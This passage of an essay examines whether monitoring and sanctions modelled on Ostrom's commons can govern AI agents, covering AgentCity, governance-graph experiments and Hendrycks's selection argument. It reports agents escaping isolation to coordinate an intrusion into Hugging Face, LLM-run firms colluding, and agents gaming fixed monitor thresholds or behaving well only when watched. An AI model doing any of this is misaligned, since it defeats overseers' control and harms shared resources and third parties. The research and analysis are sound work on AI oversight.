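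*Self-Governing Multi-Agent Systems*, a later lecture by Pitt and Mertzani (2024), listed problems that remained. One is how separate institutions should fit together, as on the rice terraces of Bali. Farmers there who are short of water should plant at different times, but planting and leaving fields fallow together keeps pests down. Yields were highest when water temples coordinated planting at a level between the single irrigation group and the whole catchment. Another problem is that members who can change any rule, including the rules for changing rules, may end up with rules that contradict one another.

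### AgentCity

Ruan and Zhang (2026) designed *AgentCity* for agents with different owners who meet on the open internet, where no single company can impose rules on everyone. It runs on a public blockchain, a ledger kept by many computers so that no one party can quietly rewrite it. Its laws are smart contracts, programs on the ledger that run as written. Agents make the laws, software carries them out, and people judge offenders. Agents cannot change the upper layers of rules.

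People write two layers of contracts that agents cannot alter. One sets the economy's purpose and hard limits, and sets up the register that links every agent to a human owner. The other sets the procedures for making laws, doing the work and judging disputes. People also choose the figures that determine how agents are treated, such as the minimum deposit, how much past performance counts toward an agent's reputation, and the point at which the system freezes an agent.

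Agents decide how to divide a goal into tasks, and what budget, deadline and quality standard each task gets. A proposal needs five sponsors, and agents discuss it for up to three rounds. At least 60 percent of them must vote, and each voter ranks all the proposals. The winning proposal is the one that beats the most rivals in one-to-one comparisons. Software then rejects it if it breaks the budget or other fixed limits. Four kinds of clerk agent keep the register, chair the debate, supply evidence and turn the decision into code. They have no vote, and the design assumes they are honest.

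Agents therefore govern the work but not the penalties, which gives them less power than Ostrom's herders had.

Penalties work as follows:

1. An agent puts down a deposit when it registers. Any agent it creates has the same owner.
2. Before anyone evaluates its work, it has to commit a digital fingerprint of its activity log, so that it can't rewrite the log later.
3. Software compares its behaviour with its usual pattern and freezes it if the difference is too great.
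4. A panel of at least five people can lift the freeze, or order the system to seize part of the deposit and lower the agent's reputation.
5. The owner bears the loss. Reputation also affects which jobs the agent wins and changes its pay by up to 25 percent either way.

According to Ruan and Zhang, deterrence requires that the chance of detection, times the deposit, times the share of the deposit that the system seizes, exceed the profit from cheating. If cheating brings in 10 units and is detected four times out of five, and the system seizes half the deposit, the deposit must exceed 25 units. Unlike expulsion, losing a deposit paid in advance penalizes even an agent that can easily leave. But the deposit has to grow with the amount an agent could gain by cheating, and an owner willing to lose the money can let the agent keep cheating until someone detects the offence.

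The design includes less peer policing than its goals suggest. Agents choose rules and build up reputations, but software and people do most of the catching and punishing.

Ruan and Zhang planned an experiment to test whether this works, with predictions and conditions for failure that they set out in advance. In a simulated economy, 200 agents draw on a common pool of resources while completing 250 tasks, grouped into ten milestones, over 200 rounds. The researchers assign 60 percent of the agents a cooperative character, 25 percent a self-interested one and 15 percent a hostile one. They compare four versions:

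- **No governance:** agents have no rules or contracts.
- **Rules by prompt:** agents deliberate and receive warnings and penalties, but only their written instructions hold them to the rules.
- **Contracts:** software enforces the rules, with no economic incentives.
- **Full system:** contracts, economic incentives and a simulated panel of judges.

The first experiment runs each of the four versions ten times. Halfway through each run, 15 hostile agents join, five of them voting as a bloc, while 20 agents with high reputations leave and one finished milestone fails its audit. A second experiment compares the first and last versions with between 50 and 1,000 agents. Ruan and Zhang predicted that ungoverned agents would complete fewer than 40 percent of the milestones and the full system more than 80 percent, with the pool staying above its danger level in over 90 percent of rounds. Ruan and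 Zhang would conclude that governance was unnecessary if ungoverned agents completed more than 60 percent.

Their April 2026 version reports only the design. The main runs were still in progress, and the only evidence that the system restrains agents came from pilot studies with five agents and mock contracts.

Even good results from the experiment would not show whether penalties make owners rein in their agents, because fixed rules replace the human judges and no owner loses real money. The comparison between prompts and contracts changes how rules are enforced but not who writes them, so it cannot show that agents obey their own rules better than rules imposed on them. The full system adds economic incentives and judges at the same time, so it would be hard to tell which one caused any improvement. The voting bloc is also the easiest kind to detect, because its five members submit identical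 rankings.

Enforcement costs money in this design too. At the default settings, the fund that pays for governance and insurance takes in about $51,000 a month and pays out $98,700, so people would have to change the settings to keep it solvent.

### Letting better rules win

Harré argues that agents may come to serve their group because groups with good rules outcompete the others, even if nobody persuades each agent to behave. He calls Ostrom's principles "alignment operators", meaning arrangements that change what agents gain from dealing with one another so that they do better by cooperating.

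Competition between groups can favour restraint, as a small example shows. Group A has eight fair agents, which take their share, and two greedy ones, which take more. Group B has two fair agents and eight greedy ones. Owners copy agents that do well. Group A prospers, and each fair agent there leaves 2 copies on average and each greedy one 2.5, giving 16 fair agents and 5 greedy ones. Group B has worn out its resources, so each fair agent leaves only half a copy on average and each greedy one leaves one, giving 1 fair agent and 8 greedy ones. Greedy agents now make up a larger share of each group, but fair agents have gone from 10 out of 20 to 17 out of 30 overall, because A grew and B shrank.

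This can't last if greedy agents keep gaining inside group A, since they will eventually take it over. Monitoring and penalties matter because they reduce the advantage of being greedy inside the group. Harré describes the balance with the Price equation, which splits the change in a population's average performance into one effect from competition between groups and another from competition within them.

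He illustrates the penalties with a prisoner's dilemma. Each player serves one year if both cooperate and two if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves three. Defecting therefore saves a year whatever the other player does. Under graduated sanctions, each defection adds a fixed penalty multiplied by the player's count of defections. If the penalty is 0.4 years, a count of three adds 1.2 years, so cooperating becomes the better choice.

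Harré expects agents that plan ahead to hold back even earlier because they can foresee the penalties, but that does not follow from his numbers. Unless the other player retaliates, a good planner would commit the two offences that still benefit it and then stop, as a calculating villager would under rising fines. Harré also suggests letting old offences count for less over time. This is more lenient towards agents that make mistakes, but it would let a patient offender wait and then offend again at a low penalty.

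Rules spread between organisations in much the same way. In Harré's model, the share *r* of organisations using a rule changes at the rate *r*(*V* − *V̄*), where *V* is the performance the rule produces minus the resources used to run it, and *V̄* is the average for all rules. Suppose half the organisations use a strict rule that brings in 12 units and uses up 3 in enforcement, while the rest use a lax one that brings in 8 and needs no enforcement. The strict rule nets 9 against an average of 8.5, so it spreads. If enforcement used up 5, the strict rule would net 7, less than the lax rule's 8, and die out. Monitoring that takes fewer resources could therefore decide which rules survive.

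He supports the model with examples, such as the body that coordinates internet domain names, but not with measurements of rules spreading among AI systems. Organisations can copy a successful AI system almost at once, so whatever succeeds spreads faster, including greed. Agents that serve their own group also may not leave others alone. A group that cooperates closely to take computing capacity from everyone else would do very well in this kind of competition. Restraint spreads only if groups that take from outsiders lose by it, which again requires someone to penalise them.

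### Members who come and go

All three proposals rely on knowing who has broken the rules before. Villagers near Mount Fuji could not change their names or families, but an AI agent can come back under a new account, and its owner can run many copies.

This objection is most damaging to the 2012 simulation, in which every agent is present from the start, has a permanent name and can never rejoin after expulsion. If a suspended agent could register again, it would return at once with a clean record, and its penalties would never rise past the first step. Harré's count of defections has the same weakness. *Governance by Design*, the study of large agent societies, adds that Ostrom's principles do not cover certifying what newcomers can do or teaching them how to behave, which both matter more when membership changes constantly.

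AgentCity has a better answer, since it lets agents come and go while their owners remain responsible. New agents begin with a reputation of 0.5, which earns normal pay, whereas an agent whose reputation has fallen to 0.2 earns 15 percent less. That agent would gain by registering again unless the system recognised its owner or the new deposit cost more than the fresh start was worth. Holding owners responsible therefore depends on whether the registrar, which the design assumes is trustworthy, can tell that two accounts belong to the same person.

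The science-fiction writer David Brin centred his own proposal on lasting identity. In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, a 2023 essay for Wired, he argued that soon only AIs will be quick enough to catch other AIs cheating, so people should set them against one another as rivals, much as someone facing a clever lawyer hires one of their own. Rivals have to be separate individuals that others can recognise, so Brin wanted each AI to have a registered identity anchored in a particular piece of hardware. He expected people and other AIs to refuse to deal with any AI that lacked one.

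His proposal fits Ostrom's cases in one respect. Rival AIs could have the same kind of incentive to expose one another as Castellón's farmers, who shared in the fines. But giving AIs identities does not by itself make them rivals. Two registered AIs may gain more by sharing the proceeds of a grab than by reporting it, and a registry restrains unregistered AIs only if most of those who control money and machines refuse to deal with them.

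## The view that people must build and back the enforcement

Brin's registry needs someone to turn unregistered agents away, and people who hold the second view think this must be a person or a company. They doubt that agents left to themselves will penalize one another, so they want people to build penalties into the platforms agents use and back them with law.

### Why noticing a breach is not enough

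An AI agent that sees in a log that another has taken ten times its share usually can't close the other agent's account or take the capacity back. Valencia's farmers were in a similar position, since they could complain but not impose a fine. Giving an agent that power creates a new danger, because an agent that can freeze its rivals can free up machines for itself by accusing them. Maine's lobstermen have that kind of power, and some cut others' trap lines on mere suspicion.

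A crowd of agents may also judge badly, and the authority in Ostrom's game had to be right more than 75 percent of the time to do any good. Five independent judges who are each right 70 percent of the time reach the right majority verdict 84 percent of the time. Five copies of one model may all make the same mistake, which would leave the panel at 70 percent. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) warns that agents that look separate may share a model and its errors, so their agreement may be weak evidence. When AI agents review scientific papers, he would choose reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and record each verdict before the reviewers see one another's.

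A penalty also has to fall on someone it can affect. An operator can copy, replace or reconfigure an agent, so Törnberg concludes that accountability has to rest on identifiable people or organisations, supported by records of what each agent did and which model it ran on. Under the rules of *Deliberative Curation*, a penalty also alerts the operator that an agent needs attention.

Holding an organisation responsible can work quickly, though crudely. *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (Zhou and Ianchenko, 2026) describes a case from 2021, when researchers at the University of Minnesota deliberately submitted bugs to Linux, the open-source operating system. Linux's leaders banned everyone with one of the university's email addresses from contributing and withdrew all the university's earlier changes, including those from people who had done nothing wrong.

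Courts would need more precise ways to assign liability. California's AB 316 stops defendants from escaping liability by blaming an AI system's autonomy, but it is harder to apply when agents from several developers act together without anyone telling them to. Srinivasan (2026), writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, proposes logs at every handover between agents, identity standards that tie each agent to its developer, and rules for dividing liability.

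Suppose three developers are 60, 30 and 10 percent at fault for $100,000 of damage. If each pays in proportion to fault, they owe $60,000, $30,000 and $10,000, and the victim loses the share of any developer that is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole sum from any of them, which gives developers a reason to keep their agents away from agents whose owners can't pay. A third option is to presume that the developer of the agent directing the others is mainly responsible, unless that developer can show otherwise.

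This view's most vivid example comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents on cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to Törnberg, the agents found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up the work and developed shared conventions. About 700 of them then joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation worked. Like Ostrom's villagers, the agents organised themselves without an outside authority, but they did so to break the rules. Nobody had given them a reason to report one another, though, so the incident doesn't show how agents with open logs and rewards for reporting would behave.

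### Testing the model inside its institution

In a 2026 position paper, *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues ask safety researchers to evaluate the "model-in-institution", meaning a model together with the rules it works under. Current alignment methods mostly aim at getting one model to respond well to people, but several well-behaved models can still exhaust a computing budget or clutter a public database that they share.

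You might give the same eight agents one shared budget, once with no rules, once with fines, and once with fines plus a way to make amends. If the budget lasts longer in one version, the rules made the difference, because the models did not change. The position paper proposes varying the model, the task, the kind of resource, the make-up of the group, who does the enforcing and how offenders can repair the damage. Törnberg proposes similar experiments with matched populations, because he regards principles taken from human institutions as hypotheses when applied to AI agents.

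Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concentrate on sanctions because rules acquire consequences there, but they state that their central claim is not that agent societies need more punishment. They want institutions that make sanctions interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible. Ostrom's cases help to show what each word could mean for AI agents:

- **Interpretable:** the offender can tell which act brought the penalty. A farmer on a rota knows when he has overrun his turn. An agent whose calls simply start failing may retry them and add to the load.
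- **Legitimate:** the penalty comes from someone with an accepted right to impose it, like the syndic whom Valencia's farmers elect.
- **Proportional:** it fits the offence, as Castellón's fines did and expulsion for a single mistake in the 2012 simulation did not.
- **Reversible:** it can end. An offender near Mount Fuji usually got his tools back for an apology and some sake.

Harsher penalties can make an institution worse on all four counts. The position paper also lists punishment cascades among the ways an agents' commons can fail. If an agent treats every penalty as an attack and retaliates, more punishment causes more damage. The paper sets out an agenda, so the evidence has to come from other work.

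### Governance graphs

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Institutional AI*, using a simulated market in which two firms, each run by a language model, sell the same two goods. Every round, each firm decides how much of each good to produce, and the price of a good falls as the total on sale rises. Each firm can make one of the goods more cheaply than its rival. If each makes only its cheaper good, both face little competition and can charge more. An earlier study by Lin and colleagues had found that language models drift into dividing the market this way without instructions to collude or any communication with each other.

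A governance graph is a public file that lists every standing a firm can have, the permitted moves between them and the consequences of each move. It works as follows:

1. A monitor, which is an ordinary program with fixed thresholds, reads the public results of each round. It looks for four signals: firms changing output sharply in the same direction at once, firms' outputs staying unusually alike for several rounds, one firm dominating a good, and a firm concentrating on one good.
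2. When the signals cross the thresholds, the monitor opens a case with the evidence attached.
3. A second program, the controller, checks that the graph allows the proposed penalty. A firm first gets a warning, which costs nothing. Fines then take 35, 75 and finally 100 percent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm can't produce anything for a fixed period, such as five rounds.
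4. The controller records each step in a log that nobody can rewrite. Every round, the firms receive a notice of their standing, what the monitor is watching and how to recover.
5. Warnings and suspensions expire. A firm earns a credit after two rounds in which the market looks healthier, and can spend it to lower its fine by one level.

As with a village's fines, deterrence depends on how often collusion is penalized and how large the penalty is. In the market in Lin and colleagues' study, the price was 100 minus half the quantity on sale, and each unit cost 40 or 50 to make. A firm that competed as well as it could earned about 1,444 a round, against 1,800 if the firms divided the market perfectly, so colluding brought in about 356 more. A fine of 35 percent of 1,800 is 630, which deters if it follows more than 56 percent of colluding rounds. A 75 percent fine deters if it follows more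 than 26 percent of them. A firm that expects only a warning has no reason to stop.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared the graph with having no rules and with a written ban on collusion in each firm's instructions. They ran each version 90 times, using three models in six pairings, and graded collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) by how far the firms had divided the market.

| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
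|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The graph reduced the average grade in all six pairings. The written ban had little effect, so telling agents the rules was not enough here. Two firms run by GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it (3.60 against 2.93).

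The details give less support to the idea that agents foresee penalties and hold back. The controller acted in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 303 warnings and 427 fines in all. The firms had notices about penalties from the start, but most seem to have learned from being fined.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Two of the monitor's signals, dominance of a good and concentration on one good, are the same measures the researchers used to grade collusion. A firm that learned to stay under the thresholds would score well even if it kept prices up another way. Total profits fell by 16 percent, which suggests more competition, but fines account for part of the fall. Some of the improvement may also come from the instructions in the notices on how to recover. The researchers acknowledge that firms might game fixed thresholds and that two firms are a narrow test.

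A market also suits fines, because firms seek profit and the controller can always deduct from it. The controller could not rely on fines against an agent that had taken over the machines the controller runs on. The framework behind the experiment, also called *Institutional AI*, aims for sanctions that make compliance an agent's best choice whatever its goals, while accepting that full safety may also require regulation.

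### Blueprints for the open internet

One experimenter controlled everything in that market, but agents on the internet belong to thousands of owners. In *Governance by Design*, Anbang Ruan of the NetX Foundation sets out the institutions these agents would need. He starts from the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who held that every society must secure resources, pursue goals, coordinate its members and preserve its values. Ruan splits each of these tasks into the same four parts, which gives him sixteen institutions.

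Three of their functions concern policing. Membership comes in tiers with different rights, and every member has a lasting cryptographic identity. Penalties range from warnings through slower service and suspension to removal and loss of a deposit. An agent's owner can appeal to arbitrators, who keep a record of precedents, and a human panel hears the hardest cases.

Ruan compared this plan with OpenClaw, an open-source system for running agents, and the registry and social network around it. He asked 64 yes-or-no questions and could answer yes to 12. After someone uploaded 1,184 malicious add-ons to the registry, OpenClaw scanned for malware and hid the files, but the attacker lost neither money nor standing. Ruan also found a clear gap between enforcement and justice, because OpenClaw could hide an add-on and the add-on's owner had no court to appeal to. The score depends on his own scheme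 and on public documents up to March 2026.

Ruan warns that membership rules without a court could exclude agents that have no way to contest the decision. His own plan risks the same problem, because it introduces membership and sanctions in the first stage and arbitration only in the third.

In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) also proposes a separation of powers. He says an agent has a logic monopoly when it plans a task, carries it out and checks the result, and he would split these jobs among independent branches. One sets the limits of the task, another does the work inside protected hardware, and a third verifies the result before anyone releases it or takes an irreversible step. An agent seeking more machines could not raise its own allowance or approve its own use of them.

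Ruan illustrates the separation of powers with an imagined cross-border payment and reports no trial of either blueprint. Governance graphs are therefore the only one of these designs with experimental results. Ruan also has an interest in the outcome, since the separated powers would run on his foundation's platform, which has its own digital token.

### What this view keeps from Ostrom and what it drops

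Ostrom would recognise much of this. Governance graphs and both of Ruan's papers use graduated sanctions, and Ruan's sixteen institutions include appeals. Ostrom would also recognise the layers, in which operators answer for their agents, platforms answer for their users, and courts settle what platforms can't. But the villagers wrote and enforced the rules themselves, and this view drops that. The firms in the market experiment had no vote on the fines.

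That omission may make larger fines necessary. Castellón's tiny fines were enough because most farmers wanted the agreement to continue. Where nobody has agreed to anything, the penalty alone has to deter violations, and the governance graph needed fines of 35 to 100 percent of a round's profit.

Agents can help set the rules without enforcing them. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, had 18 agents barter three goods for 200 rounds, during which any of them could take a partner's goods and deliver nothing. The researchers added up to 16 disruptive agents and compared eight arrangements, one of them adapted from governance graphs. Mediation performed best. Agents proposed and voted on instructions for a neutral program, which then carried out trades for those who chose to use it. The strongest of six attacks on it lowered honest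 agents' gains by 13.3 percent, and trade survived. Because the program applied the rules, no agent had to punish another. This works for swaps, where the program can hold both sides to the deal, but a shared budget would need something closer to a cap.

Törnberg suggests another way to involve users. When agents publish research, their operators would earn credits by reviewing other papers and spend them to submit their own. This deals with second-order free-riding as Nagaike did by having every eligible man take a turn on patrol. Törnberg expects some operators would write shallow reviews or collude, so the reviews would need reviewing too.

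There is also a moral reason for keeping people in charge. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that as long as people bear the consequences of what AI does, they should have a say in the values built into agent institutions, even if AI systems become able to design and run those institutions themselves.

### Enforcers who are slow, captured or absent

Critics of this view can point to the nationalised forests that Ostrom described, where many foresters took bribes. A program would not take bribes, but it can be slow when its designers want it to be careful. In the market experiment, the first penalty took effect in about the fifth round on average, and the controller refused 244 requests for suspension because the firms had not colluded for long enough in a row. This caution protects innocent firms but gives a fast offender more time. A panel of people would take longer still. AgentCity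 lets software freeze an agent at once and has people review the case afterwards, so a wrongly frozen agent and its owner bear the delay.

Capture is harder to prevent by design. Ruan notes that Meta bought Moltbook, the social network that OpenClaw's agents use, in March 2026, so one company now controls the place where their shared norms might form. He suggests voting systems that limit the power of wealthy members, waiting periods before rules change, and a guaranteed right to leave, but acknowledges that several such schemes have failed in practice. Törnberg adds that promoting judges on their record can entrench those already in post, and that appeals repeat a bias unless the people hearing them are independent. Hirano changed its detectives every year and Murcia draws its judges by lot, but users have no such control over a company that owns the platform.

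There may be no enforcer across borders. Zhou and Ianchenko describe the 1989 Basel Convention, a treaty ratified by 191 nations that restricts shipments of hazardous waste. Each country enforces it in its own way, and discarded electronics still flow from richer countries to poorer ones, where workers dismantle them cheaply and often dangerously. The owner of an AI agent could likewise move it to a country with lax rules, far more easily than anyone can ship old computers. Ruan lets each legal system decide what counts as a violation, so an agent could be suspended under one and in good standing under another.

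A platform can partly fill the gap, because its rules apply to every agent that uses it, wherever the agent's owner lives. But platforms compete for customers, and one that fines agents heavily may lose their owners to one that doesn't.

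## The view that peer policing fails for AI agents

Competition between platforms is one reason to doubt that anyone will restrain AI agents firmly. A more basic doubt is whether a fishing village's methods can work when owners can triple the number of agents in an afternoon. This doubt draws largely on work by Ostrom and her colleagues on why some groups govern themselves more easily than others.

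### The conditions that make self-government easier

Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003), in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, wrote that a commons is easier to govern when users can readily check the resource and its use, change is moderate, people meet often and know one another well, outsiders are easy to keep out, and the users themselves support monitoring and enforcement. They added that few places in the world meet all five conditions.

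Computing use is easy to monitor, which favours peer policing among AI agents. Dietz and colleagues noted that trees are easier to monitor than fish, and computing use recorded in a log is easier still. But users also have to be able to interpret the log without much effort. Suppose it shows that an agent used 500 processor-hours. If the rule is a cap of 400, the agent broke it. If the rule is that an agent may use whatever its task requires, someone has to judge what the task required, which may take nearly as much work as the task itself.

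Moderate change is the condition that agent populations are least likely to meet. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) describes how rapid growth in the number of users causes conflict. Annual sales of personal watercraft in the United States rose from about 50,000 to more than 150,000 in ten years, which led to accidents and conflicts with homeowners, fishermen and other boaters. When newcomers don't share the existing users' understanding of a resource, those users may stop limiting their own use, or even join the race to use it up. An operator can add thousands of agents in minutes and replace the model behind all of them overnight.

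Close ties help villagers because they build trust and make it easier to monitor one another. Agents can exchange messages far more often than villagers can meet, but their ties may help offenders as much as enforcers. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and encourages them to reach objectives together, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that OpenAI thinks this kind of training made its agents more willing to defer to one another. During the July intrusion into Hugging Face, some agents cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue.

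Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the others. Some refused to join, according to War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, but a refusal does not hinder the offenders unless they needed the help. The agents may also have been unrepresentative, because Anderson thinks they were unlikely to find the shared message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

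Excluding an agent is easy while it runs on one company's machines. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* points out that someone could have cut the power to the agents in the July incident. It predicts that some future agents will pay for their own computing and spread copies of themselves across several providers. To exclude such an agent, every provider would have to refuse it, including those that need the business.

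The remaining condition, users' support for enforcement, depends on what users stand to lose. Ostrom and colleagues found that people are more likely to accept limits when they depend on a resource for their living and care about its future. An agent whose task ends this afternoon has no obvious stake in next month's budget. Its owner may have one, so support would probably have to come from owners.

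### Only one globe

Ostrom and colleagues thought the lessons from local commons were encouraging, but they saw six further difficulties in governing global resources such as the climate. Each difficulty has a counterpart among AI agents.

| Difficulty | In a worldwide commons | In an agent population |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Billions of users find it harder to organise, agree on rules and enforce them | Thousands of agents may share one service, and owners can add more |
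| Cultural diversity | Users have fewer interests and ideas in common | Agents from different developers follow different instructions |
| Linked resources | Climate change affects wildlife, forests and water together | An agent short of computing capacity can buy more if it has money |
| Accelerating change | Past lessons apply less and less | Rules that suit one model may not suit its successor |
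| Unanimous agreement | A country can demand privileges before it signs a treaty | An owner or a country can stay out of a shared scheme |
| One globe | People have nowhere to move after a major mistake | A failed trial can be restarted, but a large enough grab may be permanent |

The last difficulty weakens one of the main advantages of village self-government. When many communities each try their own rules, any of them may fail, but they are very unlikely to ruin every resource in the region at once. Agents that all depend on a few cloud companies lose some of that protection.

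Large commons can sometimes be protected, though. Dietz and colleagues count the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a success. Before the treaty, concentrations of these chemicals were rising faster than that of carbon dioxide. They were rising more slowly by the early 1990s and then appeared to level off. But governments negotiated the treaty, so it is better evidence for enforcement that people build than for agents policing one another.

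### Competition between agents

Even with good records and close ties, restraint may not last if agents that take more also spread faster. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, made this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He explains that natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread more than others. AI agents can meet all three requirements, because companies adapt models to different jobs, build new versions from old ones and copy whatever does well.

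Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so when an undetected breach is profitable, its owner does better and competitors copy the design. This can happen even if nobody wants a selfish agent. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish when it spreads an agent's traits at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends.

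Greedier agents can become the majority with only a small advantage, if it lasts. If they start as one agent in 100 and leave 5 percent more copies than the others in each generation, they make up 57 percent of the population after 100 generations. That would take 2,500 years with human generations of 25 years, but less than two years with a new version every week.

Penalties could remove the advantage, and then competition would favour restraint, as Harré hopes. Hendrycks objects that punishment also favours those who are good at avoiding it. Societies have punished aggression and deception for thousands of generations without getting rid of them, because some people behave well when others are watching and selfishly when they are not. He expects that AI agents could also behave well only when watched, as Volkswagen's cars kept their emissions low only during tests.

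Fines deter less well when an agent can tell whether it is being monitored. Suppose monitors check 95 of every 100 opportunities to overuse a resource. A fine only slightly larger than the gain deters an agent that cannot tell which five they skip, but one that can tell will take those five and pay nothing, however large the fine. To deter that agent, monitoring has to be complete, or at least unpredictable.

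Hendrycks's argument rests on theory and on comparisons with biology and business, and he offers no measurements of agent populations. His definition of selfishness is also broad enough to cover an AI system that takes over someone's job, so the spread of such systems would not show that agents gain by grabbing resources. Owners also decide which agents to copy, and they have a reason to replace one that runs up penalties or takes computing capacity from their other jobs. Hendrycks answers that an agent may spread because it appears useful when it is not.

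Hendrycks nevertheless thinks that AIs policing other AIs may be the best defence against one that is already malicious. He draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who described how people in groups band together against anyone who tries to dominate them. Hendrycks proposes that cooperating AIs with different goals form a similar coalition, an "AI Leviathan", and delegate some of their power to it in return for protection. The coalition would fail against an agent stronger than all the others combined.

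The AI Leviathan is less decentralised in how it works than in its membership, because its members give power to a common body, and people help to set it up and stay involved so that the AIs do not collude against them. Hendrycks also wants government regulation, treaties and cooperation between developers to reduce the pressure to compete. He admits that competition would work against the coalition too, because AIs that need no help from people would be more efficient. He rejects the idea that agents left alone will restrain one another, but still gives a large role to peer policing that people support.

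### Failing fast and failing together

Selection needs many generations, but a group of agents can also go wrong within minutes. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) argues that agent societies can fail too fast for anyone to watch, and everywhere in the same direction. In one of his examples, from 2011, two Amazon booksellers used pricing programs that reacted to each other until the price of a biology textbook reached almost $23.7 million.

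Small reactions compound quickly. If one program always matches its rival's price and the rival always sets its price 25 percent higher, a $50 book passes $23 million after 59 rounds. At one round a day, somebody has two months to notice, but at one round a second they have only a minute.

Baronchelli's other example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when a large automated sale interacted with high-speed trading programs and American share prices plunged, then largely recovered within about half an hour. Neither case involved a resource grab, and the booksellers may not have broken any rule. The examples are good evidence that automated systems can escape the control of the people watching them, but weaker evidence that peer policing would fail, since nobody had set up any. The faster an offender gains, the less delay a system of penalties can tolerate.

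Baronchelli's point about similarity is a more direct objection to the hopeful argument, which depends on many agents penalising an offender. In the earlier example, at least 11 of the 20 other agents must refuse to trade with an offender to make its grab unprofitable. Suppose each agent correctly refuses nine times out of ten. If their mistakes are independent, fewer than 11 refuse in only about one case in 140,000. If all 20 are copies that make the same mistakes, none of them refuses in one case in ten.

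Using different models should help, as Törnberg proposed for reviewers and Anderson proposes for monitors. But models from different companies may give similar answers, so it may help less than the number of companies suggests. Baronchelli cites *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 study of that question.

Testing each agent separately would not solve this problem. Baronchelli and his colleagues had groups of LLM agents play a game that rewarded each agent for choosing the same name as its partner. The groups settled on shared names without being told to, and a group could develop a strong preference for one name that no agent showed alone. A group might come to tolerate overuse in the same way, although tolerating overuse, unlike choosing a name, harms the agent.

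Baronchelli expects a few platforms to control their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He would prefer several institutions with different powers, as in financial markets, and does not conclude that one authority should govern all agents.

### Do Ostrom's findings reach beyond small groups?

In his 2011 essay *The Future of the Commons*, the geographer David Harvey argues that Ostrom left a "scale problem" unexamined. Most of her cases involve as few as a hundred or so users. Her largest had 15,000, who relied on layers of decision-making instead of negotiating directly. Harvey says that the way a hundred farmers share water from a small river cannot be applied to global warming, and that good local solutions do not necessarily add up to a good global one.

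Agents can run into the same difficulty inside a single data centre. Suppose the centre can supply 100 units of power and ten groups of agents each set themselves a limit of 15. Even if every group enforces its limit perfectly, the centre can still end up 50 units short. A body above the groups has to set the total.

According to Understanding AI, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that 10,000 agents had worked together on one mathematical problem. That is two-thirds of the number of users in Ostrom's largest case. But those agents had one owner and a common task, and 10,000 agents with competing owners would be much harder to govern.

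Harvey is a little unfair to Ostrom. Her eighth principle deals with layers of governance, and she and her colleagues put scale first among the difficulties of worldwide commons. They disagree mainly about how much power the upper layers need. Harvey thinks large problems need a genuine hierarchy, and that protecting the Amazon, for example, would almost certainly take state authority. P2P Foundation's *David Harvey on the Fetishism of the Local and Horizontal* quotes his complaint that Ostrom avoids the word "hierarchical". If he is right, small groups of agents could still police everyday overuse, but only under a body that can overrule them.

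In *Rethinking scale in the commons by unsettling old assumptions* (2020), Smith, Garcia Lozano and Basurto argue that commons scholars tend to treat scale as a settled matter of nested levels, whereas human geographers see it as a process bound up with power. Their criticism fits AI agents well, because one agent may belong to its owner's group, a cloud company's customers and the users of a shared database, and none of these groups lies inside another. Whoever decides which group ranks highest gains power over the rest.

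### The reply from machine monitors

The strongest reply is that many of these limits are those of human monitors. Ostrom and colleagues accepted in 1999 that such limits could change. They wrote that groups relying on shared norms once had to stay small because members needed to recognise one another, but that radios, tracking devices and the Internet now let large groups monitor their members.

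Dietz and colleagues gave the example of grazing land, where private rights were expensive to enforce until barbed wire made enforcement cheap. Automatic records might likewise make limits on computing use cheap to enforce. In *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) argue that because machines decide faster than people can oversee them, enforcement must become continuous and automated instead of relying on periodic reviews.

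Machine monitors could plausibly overcome the limits of attention. But an offender may be as fast as the monitors, and faster monitoring doesn't help if the monitors all miss the same offenses, if owners have no stake in the resource, or if an excluded agent can buy capacity elsewhere. Ostrom and colleagues also cautioned that technology can inform decisions about a resource but cannot replace them, so someone still has to decide how much each agent may take.

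The reply also assumes that agents will act on the records and punish the right agent. Researchers can test both assumptions by giving agents a shared resource and the means to punish one another.

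## Whether monitoring and penalties keep human commons alive

For more than thirty years, researchers have run experiments in which groups of people share a resource and can punish one another, and others have compared dozens of real fisheries, forests and canals. Their results matter for AI agents because the argument that agents could police one another relies on the example of villages. If something other than monitoring and penalties kept the villages' commons alive, there is less reason to expect those measures to restrain agents.

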